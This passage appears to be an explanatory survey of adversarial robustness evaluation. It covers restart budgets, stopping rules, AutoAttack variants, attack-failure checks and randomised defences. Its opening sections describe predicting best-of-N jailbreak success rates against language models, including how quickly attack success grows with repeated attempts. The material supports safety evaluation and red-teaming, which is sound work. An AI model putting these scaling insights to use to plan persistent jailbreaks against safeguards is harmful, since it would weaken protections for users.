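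The formula gives no estimate for more than $n$ restarts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict success rates beyond that point. They criticised the most common method, which fits a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes and extends it. The points on the curve are not independent, because they all come from the same runs, and some are noisier than others. The method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

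Extrapolating a straight line on log-log axes can mislead even when the data have no noise. Kazdan and colleagues describe a failure rate that is the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. For example, if the surviving share is $0.95R^{-0.5}+0.05R^{-0.05}$, it drops from 34.5% at 10 restarts to 13.5% at 100. The curve looks nearly straight over that range, but a line through the two points predicts 2.1% at 10,000 restarts, when the true value is 4.1%. The evaluator would overestimate the attack because the slow term makes up most of the surviving share by then.

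### Predicting success at a thousand attempts

A better approach is to fit the distribution of $p$ and calculate the curve from it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks with a method called SABER. Here each attempt draws a new version of the prompt and a new response, and $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given harmful request.

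SABER first makes $n$ attempts at every request and counts the successes. It then chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make those counts most likely, allowing for the fact that a count from $n$ attempts is only a rough measure of $p$. In the version that worked best, it finally takes the observed success rate after $n$ attempts and extends it to a larger number $N$:

$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1-\bigl(1-\text{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

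The share of requests that have resisted every attempt so far falls as a power law in the number of attempts, so extrapolating from a measured share requires fitting only the exponent $a$. If 22.5% of requests still resist after 100 attempts and $a=0.3$, about 11.3% should still resist after 1,000.

To test it, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, for every combination of three attack methods, two language models and two graders. They then used SABER to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 of the attempts at each request. Across the twelve combinations, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline, which puts each request's observed success rate into the single-input formula. The baseline's main weakness is that it estimates $p$ as zero for any request with no success in 100 attempts,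 and so predicts that no number of attempts will succeed.

The average error makes prediction look slightly easier than it was, because in six of the twelve combinations the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was above 97%. A method that already expects attacks to succeed on most requests has little room for error there. On the other six, the average error was 2.5 points for SABER and 17.3 for the baseline, so SABER was still much more accurate. SABER's worst error was 6.05 points, when it predicted a success rate of 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. It therefore predicted that 17.5% of requests would resist all 1,000 attempts, about one and a half times the true 11.4%.

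SABER also tends to underestimate. Its prediction was too low in nine combinations, too high in two and exact in one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but have not explained it. In a safety evaluation, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make the model look more resistant than it is.

The fitted values of $a$ ran from 0.15 to 1.44, so a success rate measured at one budget is a poor guide to success at larger budgets. Making ten times as many attempts removes 29% of the surviving requests at $a=0.15$ and 96% at $a=1.44$. Two attacks can therefore change rank as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that uses random text changes did worse on a single attempt than one that uses a trained attack model, but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, against 75.2% for the other, as judged by the same grader.

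### What happens when the tail is wrong

SABER assumes that attempts at a request are independent with a fixed $p$, so it does not cover attacks that learn from earlier failures. It also assumes that $p$ follows a Beta distribution across requests. Feng and colleagues checked the second assumption with goodness-of-fit tests, and nine of the twelve combinations passed. In the other three, unusually many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. The predictions for those three were still reasonably accurate, but extrapolating tenfold from 100 attempts is a fairly easy test.

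The outcome at large budgets depends on the requests whose $p$ is hardest to estimate. Schaeffer and colleagues note that $n$ attempts cannot resolve differences between values of $p$ below $1/n$. A fitted distribution has to match the number of requests that had no success, but how $p$ varies within that group depends on the distribution's assumed shape. The two test sets in the table above differ in how $p$ varies within this group, and fitting a plain Beta distribution to the second would greatly underestimate the surviving share at a million restarts.

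Feng and colleagues offer an extension that adds a group at $p=0$. This makes the model more realistic, but the data used to estimate the group's size barely distinguish that group from one with very small $p$. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried a version of this on other jailbreak data, with 100 attempts per request. The fit missed the measured success rates, and the paper draws no conclusions about larger budgets. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while many others succeeded rarely, and the paper attributes the poor fit to the Beta assumption. That may be only part of the explanation, because a Beta distribution can have peaks at both ends when $a$ and $b$ are below 1. The paper also fitted its model by matching averages and variances, a cruder method than the one in SABER.

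Predictions become especially fragile when the question is turned around to ask how many attempts an attacker needs. Rearranging SABER's formula gives

$$N = n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR}(n)}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/a}$$

for a target success rate $\tau$. Say 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and the target is 95%. With $a=0.4$ the attacker needs 3,200 attempts, with $a=0.3$ about 10,000, and with $a=0.2$ about 102,000. (The text of Feng and colleagues describes small values of $a$ as making high success rates cheap to reach, which is the reverse of what their formula implies.) In their own tests the formula did well over short distances. For one combination it predicted 466 attempts to reach 95%, and the true number was 484, but the data already covered 200 attempts.

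More inputs or more attempts per input can improve the estimate of $a$. In simulations with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimates from about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Kazdan and colleagues instead give the next attempt to whichever case has had the fewest successes so far. More attempts on an easy case add little, because whether its $p$ is 0.25 or 0.75 makes no difference at large budgets. The fit remains valid with uneven numbers of attempts, provided that each choice depends only on past results.

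None of these experiments used image classifiers. The mathematics also applies to PGD restarts, and the independence assumption fits them better than it fits many attacks on language models. But an evaluator would have to check whether a Beta distribution describes the hard images on a robust classifier well enough to predict the results of 10,000 restarts from 100.

### Do classical stopping rules help?

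When to stop restarting is an old problem in optimisation. Multistart methods run a local search from many random points and keep the best result. The classical treatment, Boender and Rinnooy Kan's *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, dates from the 1980s and treats repeated results as evidence that the search can stop. If 100 searches keep arriving at the same five optima, there are probably no others worth finding.

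Suppose $R$ restarts have found $w$ different optima. Starting from a uniform prior over the number of optima and over the relative sizes of the regions that lead to them, Boender and Rinnooy Kan derived the expected total number of optima:

$$\frac{w(R-1)}{R-w-2}.$$

The expected share of the search region that leads to an optimum already found is

$$\frac{(R-w-1)(R+w)}{R(R-1)}.$$

One of their rules stops the search when the first quantity, rounded to a whole number, equals $w$. Another stops it when the second passes a chosen threshold. Their more elaborate rules weigh the effort of further searches against the harm of missing something.

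Here is what the two formulas give after 100 restarts:

| Different optima found | Expected total number | Share of region covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 103 | 74% |
| 90 | 1,114 | 17% |
| 97 | 9,603 | 4% |
| 98 or more | undefined | undefined |

With five distinct optima, the estimate is clear and sensible. When nearly every restart ends at a new optimum, the estimates become very large. The underlying theory also requires the number of restarts, $R$, to be greater than $w+2$, where $w$ is the number of distinct optima found, so it gives no estimate when 100 restarts find 98 or more. PGD is often in this situation, given how many separate peaks Mądry and colleagues found around single images.

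More restarts don't fix the first rule either, because its condition works out to $R>2w^2+3w+2$. Ten optima require more than 232 restarts, and 1,000 optima require more than two million. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) also criticizes classical rules of this kind because they can need more searches than the square of the number of minima found. Boender and Rinnooy Kan themselves warned that the rule could run for an extremely long time on a function with many minima that are hard to reach. Their test functions had between 2 and 10 minima.

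Newer rules have related problems. Cordeiro de Amorim compared several on k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into groups that also depends on its random start. On 19 of the 34 data sets, a rule by Ohsaki and Yamakawa did not stop within 1,000 restarts in any of 200 repetitions. Each optimum found only once adds a term to the rule's criterion that never shrinks to zero, so the rule can run indefinitely if restarts keep finding rare optima.

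Cordeiro de Amorim's own rule always stops, but for a reason that makes it unsuitable for attacks. Before any results are in, each of $R$ independent restarts is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the last one beats all the others is at most $1/R$. The rule stops once its estimate of the chance of improvement drops below half of a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the $1/R$ bound alone forces a stop at 40 restarts, however varied the results have been. This is reasonable for clustering, where another improvement would usually be tiny. In an attack, the chance of success can be small on the *next* restart but large over the next thousand, and a single success changes the verdict on an image. An image with $p=0.01$ survives 40 restarts 67% of the time.

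All of these rules also try to learn about the set of optima, which is more than the evaluator needs. Nehzati and Cussen note that counting solutions from a finite number of runs is ill-posed unless the number of possible outcomes is finite. The evaluator can instead score each attack run as a success or a failure. The bound of $3/R$ after $R$ failures then holds regardless of how many peaks the loss surface has.

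### Choosing the number of restarts

Since no finite number of restarts can rule out every small $p$, the evaluator has to decide which values matter. Call the smallest of these $p_{\min}$. The number of restarts per input should then be at least

$$R=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}\approx\frac{3}{p_{\min}}.$$

The attacker's budget is a natural guide to $p_{\min}$. An attacker with $M$ restarts per input has a 63% chance of breaking an input with $p=1/M$, and a much smaller chance when $p$ is far below that. Setting $p_{\min}=1/M$ means that the evaluator runs three times as many restarts as the attacker, in order to identify the vulnerable inputs reliably. If the evaluator only wants to know what share of inputs would survive that attacker, $M$ restarts per input are enough, because the experiment copies the attack.

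The 95% applies to each input separately. If $p=0.01$ for each of 100 images, an evaluator who uses 299 restarts per image should expect to miss about five. A 95% chance of missing none requires 754 restarts per image. This difference matters when someone wants to certify that each image on a list survived, and much less when they report an average over the test set.

An evaluator who needs only robust accuracy can stop attacking each input after the first success, so the total number of runs is less than $R$ times the number of inputs. With the Beta distribution from the worked example, a limit of 10,000 restarts requires about 810 runs per image on average. A sensible compromise is to run perhaps 20 restarts on every input, even after an attack succeeds, to see how $p$ varies, and then use the remaining runs on the inputs that have not yet been successfully attacked.

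A paper should report its choice of $p_{\min}$ next to the result, for example "Robust accuracy was 52% after 299 restarts per image, enough for a 95% chance of breaking an image with $p=0.01$." Readers can then see what the search could have missed, at least for this attack on this trained network (how many networks to train is a separate question). For a $p_{\min}$ of one in a million, the formula gives about three million restarts per surviving image. When that many are needed, it is usually worth looking for an attack with a higher $p$.

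## When does a better attack help more than further restarts?

A restart can change the result for an image only if it leads the search somewhere new. Plain restarts add random noise to the pixels, and an adversarially trained network barely reacts to such noise because it was trained to ignore small changes. Each run therefore starts with nearly the same class scores and gradient, and tends to end in a similar place. The runs are still statistically independent, but the probability $p$ that a run succeeds is close to 0 or 1 for most images, so 20 runs fool the network on few more images than one run does. Changing the attack itself can raise $p$ on images where it was close to 0.

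### Starting points that differ in the output

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, measured how similar plain restarts are. They drew ten random starts for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and fed them to an adversarially trained network. Two starts for the same image were on average 1.42 apart in pixel space but only 0.38 apart in the network's logits. Their gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

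Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) looks for starting points with different logits. Each restart works as follows:

1. Draw a random point in the allowed region, as plain PGD does, and a random list of weights $w$, with one number between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Take two steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, $w^\top f(x)$, using the pixel limit $\varepsilon$ as the step size:
$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\left(x_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x w^\top f(x_k)\right)\right).$$
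3. Run ordinary PGD from the resulting point.

If the weights $w$ are 0.9 for "cat" and −0.8 for "dog", the two extra steps push the image towards "cat" and away from "dog". The next restart draws new weights and pushes the image in a different direction. ODI starts were 1.5 times as far apart as plain starts in pixel space and 17 times as far apart in the logits. The cosine similarity of their gradients also fell to 0.67.

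Tashiro and colleagues then attacked six published defences with 20 restarts of each kind. On five of them, going from one plain start to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, and replacing the 20 plain starts with ODI starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 4.5 points. On the sixth, feature scattering, the extra plain starts lowered it by 3.2 points and ODI by another 17.0, to 39.5%. Each restart takes 22 steps with ODI and 20 with plain PGD, so 20 ODI restarts take as many steps as 22 plain ones, and two more plain restarts could hardly close these gaps.

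A single ODI run did worse than a single plain PGD run, probably because a random push in the output often goes the wrong way for the attacker. ODI overtook plain PGD after a few restarts, so an evaluator who can run the attack only once should not expect ODI to help.

ODI also helped much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On the adversarially trained networks from Mądry's group, replacing 20 plain restarts with 20 ODI restarts lowered accuracy from 46.03% to 44.32% on CIFAR-10, but only from 90.31% to 90.06% on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues needed 1,000 restarts of 1,050 steps each to reach 88.13% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, their untuned attack used 440 steps per image and beat a carefully tuned PGD attack that used 180,000 steps and left accuracy at 44.51%.

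### A better step size and a better loss

A good starting point doesn't help if the attack then takes bad steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the package of four attacks used for many of the figures in earlier sections. Its main component is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically.

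APGD begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, which is wide enough to carry a pixel across its whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size. It also halves the step size if the previous check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the run resumes from the best point found so far. Large early steps explore the region, and small late steps climb the most promising peak. (APGD also adds momentum: each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move.)

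Croce and Hein also changed the loss. The usual loss, $-\ln q$, is called cross-entropy, and its gradient shrinks to zero as $q$, the probability of the correct class, approaches 1. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but it can push $q$ so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{m-c}{t_1-t_3}.$$

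Here $c$ is the logit of the correct class, $m$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 4 and 1. The loss is $-6/9$, or about −0.67, and multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it.

Croce and Hein compared these changes on 43 robust networks at equal budgets. They tried PGD with three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. The table shows average robust accuracy for APGD and for the version of PGD that most often did best.

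| Attack | Cross-entropy loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with a fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss gained 4.4 to 5.5 points on average, and the automatic step size gained 0.8 to 1.9. These averages include some networks on which cross-entropy fails almost completely, so the typical gain from DLR may be smaller. With cross-entropy, APGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with gradient masking, where a constant step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best, much as large steps did for Mosbach and colleagues.

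### Several kinds of attack

AutoAttack starts with one run of APGD using cross-entropy. It then runs targeted APGD with the DLR loss nine times, each time aiming for a different wrong class. The third attack, targeted FAB, is also run nine times, and the last is Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

Like ODI's random weights, the nine target classes send each run in a different direction. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted APGD runs left lower accuracy than five random restarts of the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks, by as much as 12.5 points. The targeted attack had the advantage of four extra runs, but four more random restarts would probably not have lowered accuracy by another 12 points. On six of nine MNIST networks, the five random restarts did better even with fewer runs.

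FAB uses restarts differently from PGD. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* to find the *smallest* change that makes a network misclassify an image. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves to a nearby point on it, with a pull back towards the original image. The first run starts at the original image. Every later run starts from a random point at a distance of

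$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min(u,\varepsilon),$$

where $u$ is the size of the smallest successful change so far. The starting points therefore move closer to the image as the attack improves. Until a run succeeds within $\varepsilon$, the distance stays at $\varepsilon/2$, so the formulas for independent restarts still hold for the question of whether the image is robust at that limit.

Using several kinds of attack protects the evaluator when one of them fails badly. One network classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly, and APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 89.48%, while targeted APGD lowered it to zero. AutoAttack lowered another defence's robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. FAB broke no images on that defence, and Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks. An evaluator who ran only FAB might have found no weakness there, even with many more restarts.

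AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the developers had reported on 48 of 49 networks with deterministic defences, by more than 10 points on 13 of them. For the remaining network, the developers had reported 52.81% accuracy using 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack found 52.84%. A large number of restarts can therefore match a varied package of attacks, provided the restarted attack suits the network.

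### Learning from earlier runs

ODI draws its weights the same way for every network. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recorded the weights that had led to successful attacks on 11 networks and found that they were not evenly spread. Successful runs tended to start by lowering the score of the correct class on some networks, as one would expect, but by raising it on others, which Liu and colleagues suspect is a sign of gradient masking.

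Adaptive Auto Attack uses its first restart to guide later ones. The first restart draws random weights for every image, and the attack adds up the weights from all the successful runs. In later restarts, it uses the signs of these totals to choose whether the weight for the correct class leans positive or negative. It also picks one other class at random and gives it a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, again based on the sign of the total. The remaining weights stay random.

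Before each restart, the attack also ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest, which are the least likely to break. The share it drops grows from zero to 97% over the restarts, and the remaining images get longer runs.

The next table shows how much each change contributed when all attacks had five restarts and about 500 steps per image. The figures are robust accuracies (%) on four defences.

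| Defence | Plain PGD | PGD with ODI | With learned directions | With hard images dropped as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 60.65 | 59.74 | 59.65 | 59.51 |
| Self-adaptive training | 54.29 | 53.49 | 53.34 | 53.26 |
| OAAT | 51.50 | 51.13 | 51.09 | 51.00 |
| Feature scattering | 52.98 | 38.56 | 37.92 | 36.75 |

ODI accounted for at least about three quarters of the total gain in every row. Learned directions added between 0.04 and 0.64 points, and dropping images added between 0.08 and 1.17. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the starts, and much less came from learning which variations work.

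On average, the full method lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.1 points more than AutoAttack did, but it used about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. The pretrained network of Hendrycks and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 54.76% under the full method and 54.92% under AutoAttack. Because these results are so close, it is more likely that Mosbach's lower figure of 52.9% was partly due to the subset of images tested.

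Dropping images is sensible for estimating average accuracy on a fixed budget, but it weakens the evidence about individual images. An image dropped after two restarts counts as robust in the final figure, although two failed attempts are only weak evidence of robustness. The evaluator should not apply the $3/R$ bound to such an image with $R$ set to the total number of restarts.

### How to count the cost

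Comparing attacks by their number of steps can be misleading, because some steps take more computation than others. A forward pass computes the network's output for an input, and a backward pass computes the gradient. A PGD step takes one of each. A Square Attack query takes one forward pass and no backward pass. A FAB step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and each FAB restart ends with three more forward passes.

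For an image that survives all of AutoAttack, the total is

$$200+1{,}800+2{,}727+5{,}000=9{,}727\ \text{passes}$$

for the four attacks in order, assuming 100 steps per run. More than half of this goes to Square Attack. A plain PGD run of 100 steps takes 200 passes, so an evaluator who wants to compare AutoAttack with restarts at equal cost should allow PGD about 48 restarts. Comparing it with one PGD run would mix up the quality of the attack with the size of its budget.

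Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*. They wrapped each network in a program that counts every forward and backward pass, including those an attack uses for restarts or for tuning its own settings. After 2,000 passes on an image, the program stops the attack and keeps the best result so far.

The benchmark scores attacks by how small a change they need. For each attack, it plots robust accuracy against the size of the allowed change and measures the area $A$ under the curve. A strong attack has a small area because accuracy falls quickly. The score, which Cinà and colleagues call optimality, is

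$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*},$$

where $\rho$ is accuracy on unaltered images, $A^*$ is the area when every image gets the best result of any attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the size at which that combined attack breaks every image. An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%.

Restarts can lower this score. With a limit on the total change across all pixels, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART software library scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues found in the code that ART used five random starts by default and the original used one. *AttackBench* runs APGD repeatedly with different limits to find the smallest change that works, and five starts at each limit used up the budget before the search reached smaller limits. With the usual limit on the change to each pixel, the gap was smaller, with 97.5% for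 the original and 77.5% for ART.

This result depends on the fixed budget and on the search for the smallest change. An evaluator who tests a single limit on the size of the change, and has enough compute for five full runs, loses nothing by making them. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a December 2025 summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, describes the opposite bias in ordinary comparisons, where nobody limits the budget and an attack with built-in restarts gets an unfair advantage.

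The number of passes is still an imperfect measure of how much computation an attack needs. In one *AttackBench* comparison on CIFAR-10, the attacks APGD and DDN both scored 92.9%. APGD used about 1,530 passes per image and DDN about 2,000, but APGD took two and a half times as long to run. The number of passes also excludes any tuning that a researcher does by hand beforehand. If someone tries three step sizes on the test images and reports only the best, a fair count includes all three.

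### Random starts inside AutoAttack

Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched AutoAttack's components on and off to see which matter (*Less is More?*, July 2025). They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on four networks. With the standard pixel limit, starting from a random point instead of the original image made no difference to the first attack's success rate on two of the networks. The success rate fell from 40.3% to 40.0% on the third network and rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the fourth, which has gradient masking. After all four attacks had run, the random start changed the result by at most 0.2 points on any network.

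The benefit of a random start seems to depend on the network, but the evidence is weak. Melis and colleagues used one seed, and the largest difference was 13 images. They also compared one random start with none, so their results don't show what 20 starts would add.

The choice of attacks mattered far more. On the masked network, adding Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. On the other three networks, adding FAB and Square Attack to the two APGD attacks raised it by at most 0.1 points, while the number of passes per image rose from roughly 1,300 to about 6,000. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra attacks are not worth the computation on networks without masking. However, evaluators rarely know in advance whether a network has masking, and running Square Attack is one way to find out.

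AutoAttack has been described as the most used framework for evaluating robustness, five years after its release. RobustBench adopted it for its public ranking. *AttackBench* provides an online ranking of the attacks themselves, which evaluators can use to choose a stronger implementation.

### Is the attack working at all?

Some simple checks should come before a large number of restarts. Carlini and colleagues recommend running the attack with no limit on pixel changes, where it should succeed on every image. Changing each pixel by up to half the brightness range can already turn every image into the same solid grey, on which no classifier can do better than guessing. If the attack still fails on some images, it is faulty.

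They also recommend doubling the number of steps, which should not raise the success rate if the original runs were long enough. Gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones, on individual images as well as on average. Running several nearly identical attacks, such as PGD with and without a random start, is of little use. They still advise trying random starts at least once, and note that earlier work found at least ten starts to be effective.

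No single check is enough. An attack whose gradient is always zero passes the doubling test because it fails equally often with 100 steps and with 200. Removing the pixel limit reveals the problem, because the attack still fails when a working one should succeed.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), turned such advice into six automatic tests:

| Problem | Sign of the problem | Usual remedy |
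|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or the computation returns an error | Approximate the component that causes it |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more among points extremely close to the image | Average the loss over nearby points |
| Lost success | The run passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that fails | Return the best point of the run |
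| Unfinished search | The best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a simplified copy of the network but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on pixel changes | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most used Python libraries for adversarial attacks had an error that could lose successes the attack had already found.

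Pintor and colleagues then re-evaluated several defences on 100 images each. One was defensive distillation, a training method that saturates the network's final layer and makes the gradient numerically useless. The original attack left robust accuracy at 95%, but when they computed the gradient from the logits instead, it fell to 1%.

Suppose an evaluator had responded to the original result by running 1,000 restarts per image. Wherever the computed gradient is exactly zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, so the restarts only test 1,000 samples of random noise. If all of them fail on an image, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is 0.3%. That bound is correct for the broken attack, but a working attack succeeds on almost all of these images, so the extra restarts would have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

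A second defence, which combined several networks, scored 48% against PGD with 10 steps and 0% against PGD with 100 steps. Ten restarts of the short attack would have taken as many steps in total as one long run, but each would have stopped after 10 steps.

The tests can also flag an evaluation when little is wrong with the reported figure. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a pixel limit on six published robust networks and called all six evaluations unreliable, because on every network the attack failed on some of the ten images they tried. AutoAttack had measured the accuracy of one of these networks, trained with extra unlabelled images, at 59.53%. Adaptive Auto Attack, which uses different starting points and an uneven budget, lowered that only to 59.42%. An attack can therefore fail on some images without a pixel limit and still come close to the best known result at 8/255.

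## What counts as success when the model's output is itself random?

When a defence adds fresh noise to each input, or a language model samples its responses, an input that succeeds once may fail when sent again. Each input $x$ therefore has an error probability $q(x)$, the share of random draws on which the system answers wrongly. This is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier but can be anything in between for a randomised one. The attacker's success then depends on both how high the attack can push $q$ and how many draws the attacker gets, and a count of successes over many restarts does not separate these two factors.

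### An attack that changes nothing

Suppose a randomised classifier labels an unaltered photograph correctly on 98% of its noise draws. An evaluator runs 50 restarts of an "attack" that never changes a pixel, and counts the attack as successful if the classifier is wrong after any restart. The classifier is right all 50 times with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, so this useless attack has about a 64% chance of being counted as successful.

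The problem gets worse if the attack checks for success after every step, which is good practice on a deterministic network. Fifty runs of 100 steps give the classifier 5,000 chances to make a mistake. An image it misclassifies once in 1,000 draws will then count as broken more than 99% of the time.

Errors caused by the defence's noise are real, and an attacker who can resend an input will benefit from them, but their number doesn't measure how well the attack searches. A simple control is to send each unaltered image to the classifier as many times as the attack queries it, and to report how many images are misclassified at least once.

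Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) faced this problem with *ME-Net*, a defence that deletes a random selection of pixels, reconstructs the picture from its overall structure and classifies the result. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 with 100-step runs and counted an image as correctly classified only if every restart of the attack failed. The table compares its robust accuracy (%) with that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method, which has no randomness at test time.

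| Defence | 10 restarts | 20 restarts | 50 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 43.4 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| ME-Net | 48.7 | 47.2 | 44.8 |

Going from 10 to 50 restarts lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for ME-Net and by 1.7 points for the deterministic network, so ME-Net's lead shrank from 5.3 points to 3.1. Yang and colleagues call their rule a "hard success criterion" and suggest that training with restarts could offset the drop in accuracy, though they thought the computation required was hard to justify.

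Their results don't show how much of ME-Net's extra loss came from the noise alone. Some of the loss may be genuine, because fresh random masks also change the direction of the search. Testing unaltered images under 50 masks each would have helped separate the two effects.

### Fix the noise, average over it, or test again

One remedy, recommended by Carlini and colleagues, is to remove the randomness temporarily by drawing a single noise value and using it for every query. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, because randomness can no longer explain the failure. Once the attack works, the evaluator can bring the randomness back gradually and check that the success rate starts to fall.

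With the noise switched on, the gradient differs from draw to draw. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so wherever the average gradient is weak, noise can push a pixel in the wrong direction. The attack can reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over $k$ draws at each step:

$$g=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y;r_i).$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th noise draw. The random error in $g$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so averaging over 100 draws cuts it to a tenth but makes each step take 100 times as much computation. Researchers call this technique expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging over a moderate number of draws is often enough. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence with an enormous number of possible noise values may be no harder to attack, because an input that works consistently under some of them tends to work under new ones too.

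The last remedy is to use fresh noise to retest any input the attack finds. Suppose each of 50 restarts ends at an input that fools the classifier with probability $q=0.02$. There is a 64% chance that at least one input appears to succeed, but that input will fool the classifier only about twice in 100 further tries. An input with $q=0.9$ will fool it about 90 times. The evaluator can report the average of $q$ if the attacker gets one submission, or use $1-(1-q)^m$ if the attacker gets $m$. This estimate must exclude the draws used to select the input, because selection favours inputs that happened to succeed on those draws.

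ME-Net's first evaluation did not average gradients over the masks, but it did use an approximation to compute gradients through the reconstruction step, which has no usable gradient. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) suggested combining that approximation with averaging, which had already defeated several defences of this kind. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then selected ME-Net for a new attack, partly because similar random defences had been broken by attacks designed around them. Lucas and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that defences with good initial results can be vulnerable to attacks aimed at their weak components. The ME-Net figures above therefore illustrate how the scoring rule behaves, but they are poor evidence that ME-Net is robust.

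### A defence that takes a vote

A defence can also average over its own noise. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, add noise to the features the network computes from the image. The last part of the network classifies 100 noisy versions of these features, and the classifier returns the most common answer. If too few of the 100 results agree on that answer, the classifier can refuse to give one.

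Voting makes the output much more predictable. If two classes compete and the correct one wins 60% of single draws, it wins a vote of 100 draws about 97% of the time. Addepalli and colleagues put the probability of a wrong vote at 0.0045 for answers that the classifier accepts as correct. If that probability applied independently to every query, an attacker who sent the same image 100 times would have a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. They also describe removing the remaining randomness by drawing the 100 noise vectors once and reusing them for every image.

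Averaging gradients did not strengthen the attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 54.0% against ordinary 100-step PGD, 54.4% when the attack averaged over 10 draws and 54.6% when it averaged over 50 or 100. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that the ordinary gradients were already reliable. That is plausible because they had trained the network to give similar outputs with and without noise.

The noise also contributed little to robustness. Against a combination of six attacks, the network had 51.0% robust accuracy with the vote and 50.6% with the noise switched off. On unaltered images, accuracy was 77.7% with the vote and 80.5% without noise. The vote was more useful for deciding when to refuse an answer, one of the method's main purposes.

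One of their checks for gradient masking is weaker than it looks. They found that the gradient-free Square Attack did worse than gradient-based attacks and took this as a sign that the gradients were not masked. But Carlini and colleagues warn that existing gradient-free attacks generally do badly on randomised models. Accuracy under Square Attack was 70.4% for the voting network and 55.5% for a comparable deterministic one, although the two were within about a percentage point of each other against the six gradient-based attacks. Square Attack keeps changes that seem to help, so random variation in the output may have led it to keep changes that didn't. Running the same check with fixed noise vectors would have been more informative.

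### How much robustness comes from the noise?

Lucas and colleagues also compared three other randomised defences with fixed-noise versions. The first, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. Its fixed and random versions were equally robust to PGD when each vote used about five or more copies, and the original method uses 100. The second defence uses an energy-based model to clean up noisy images, and its fixed and random versions also behaved almost identically.

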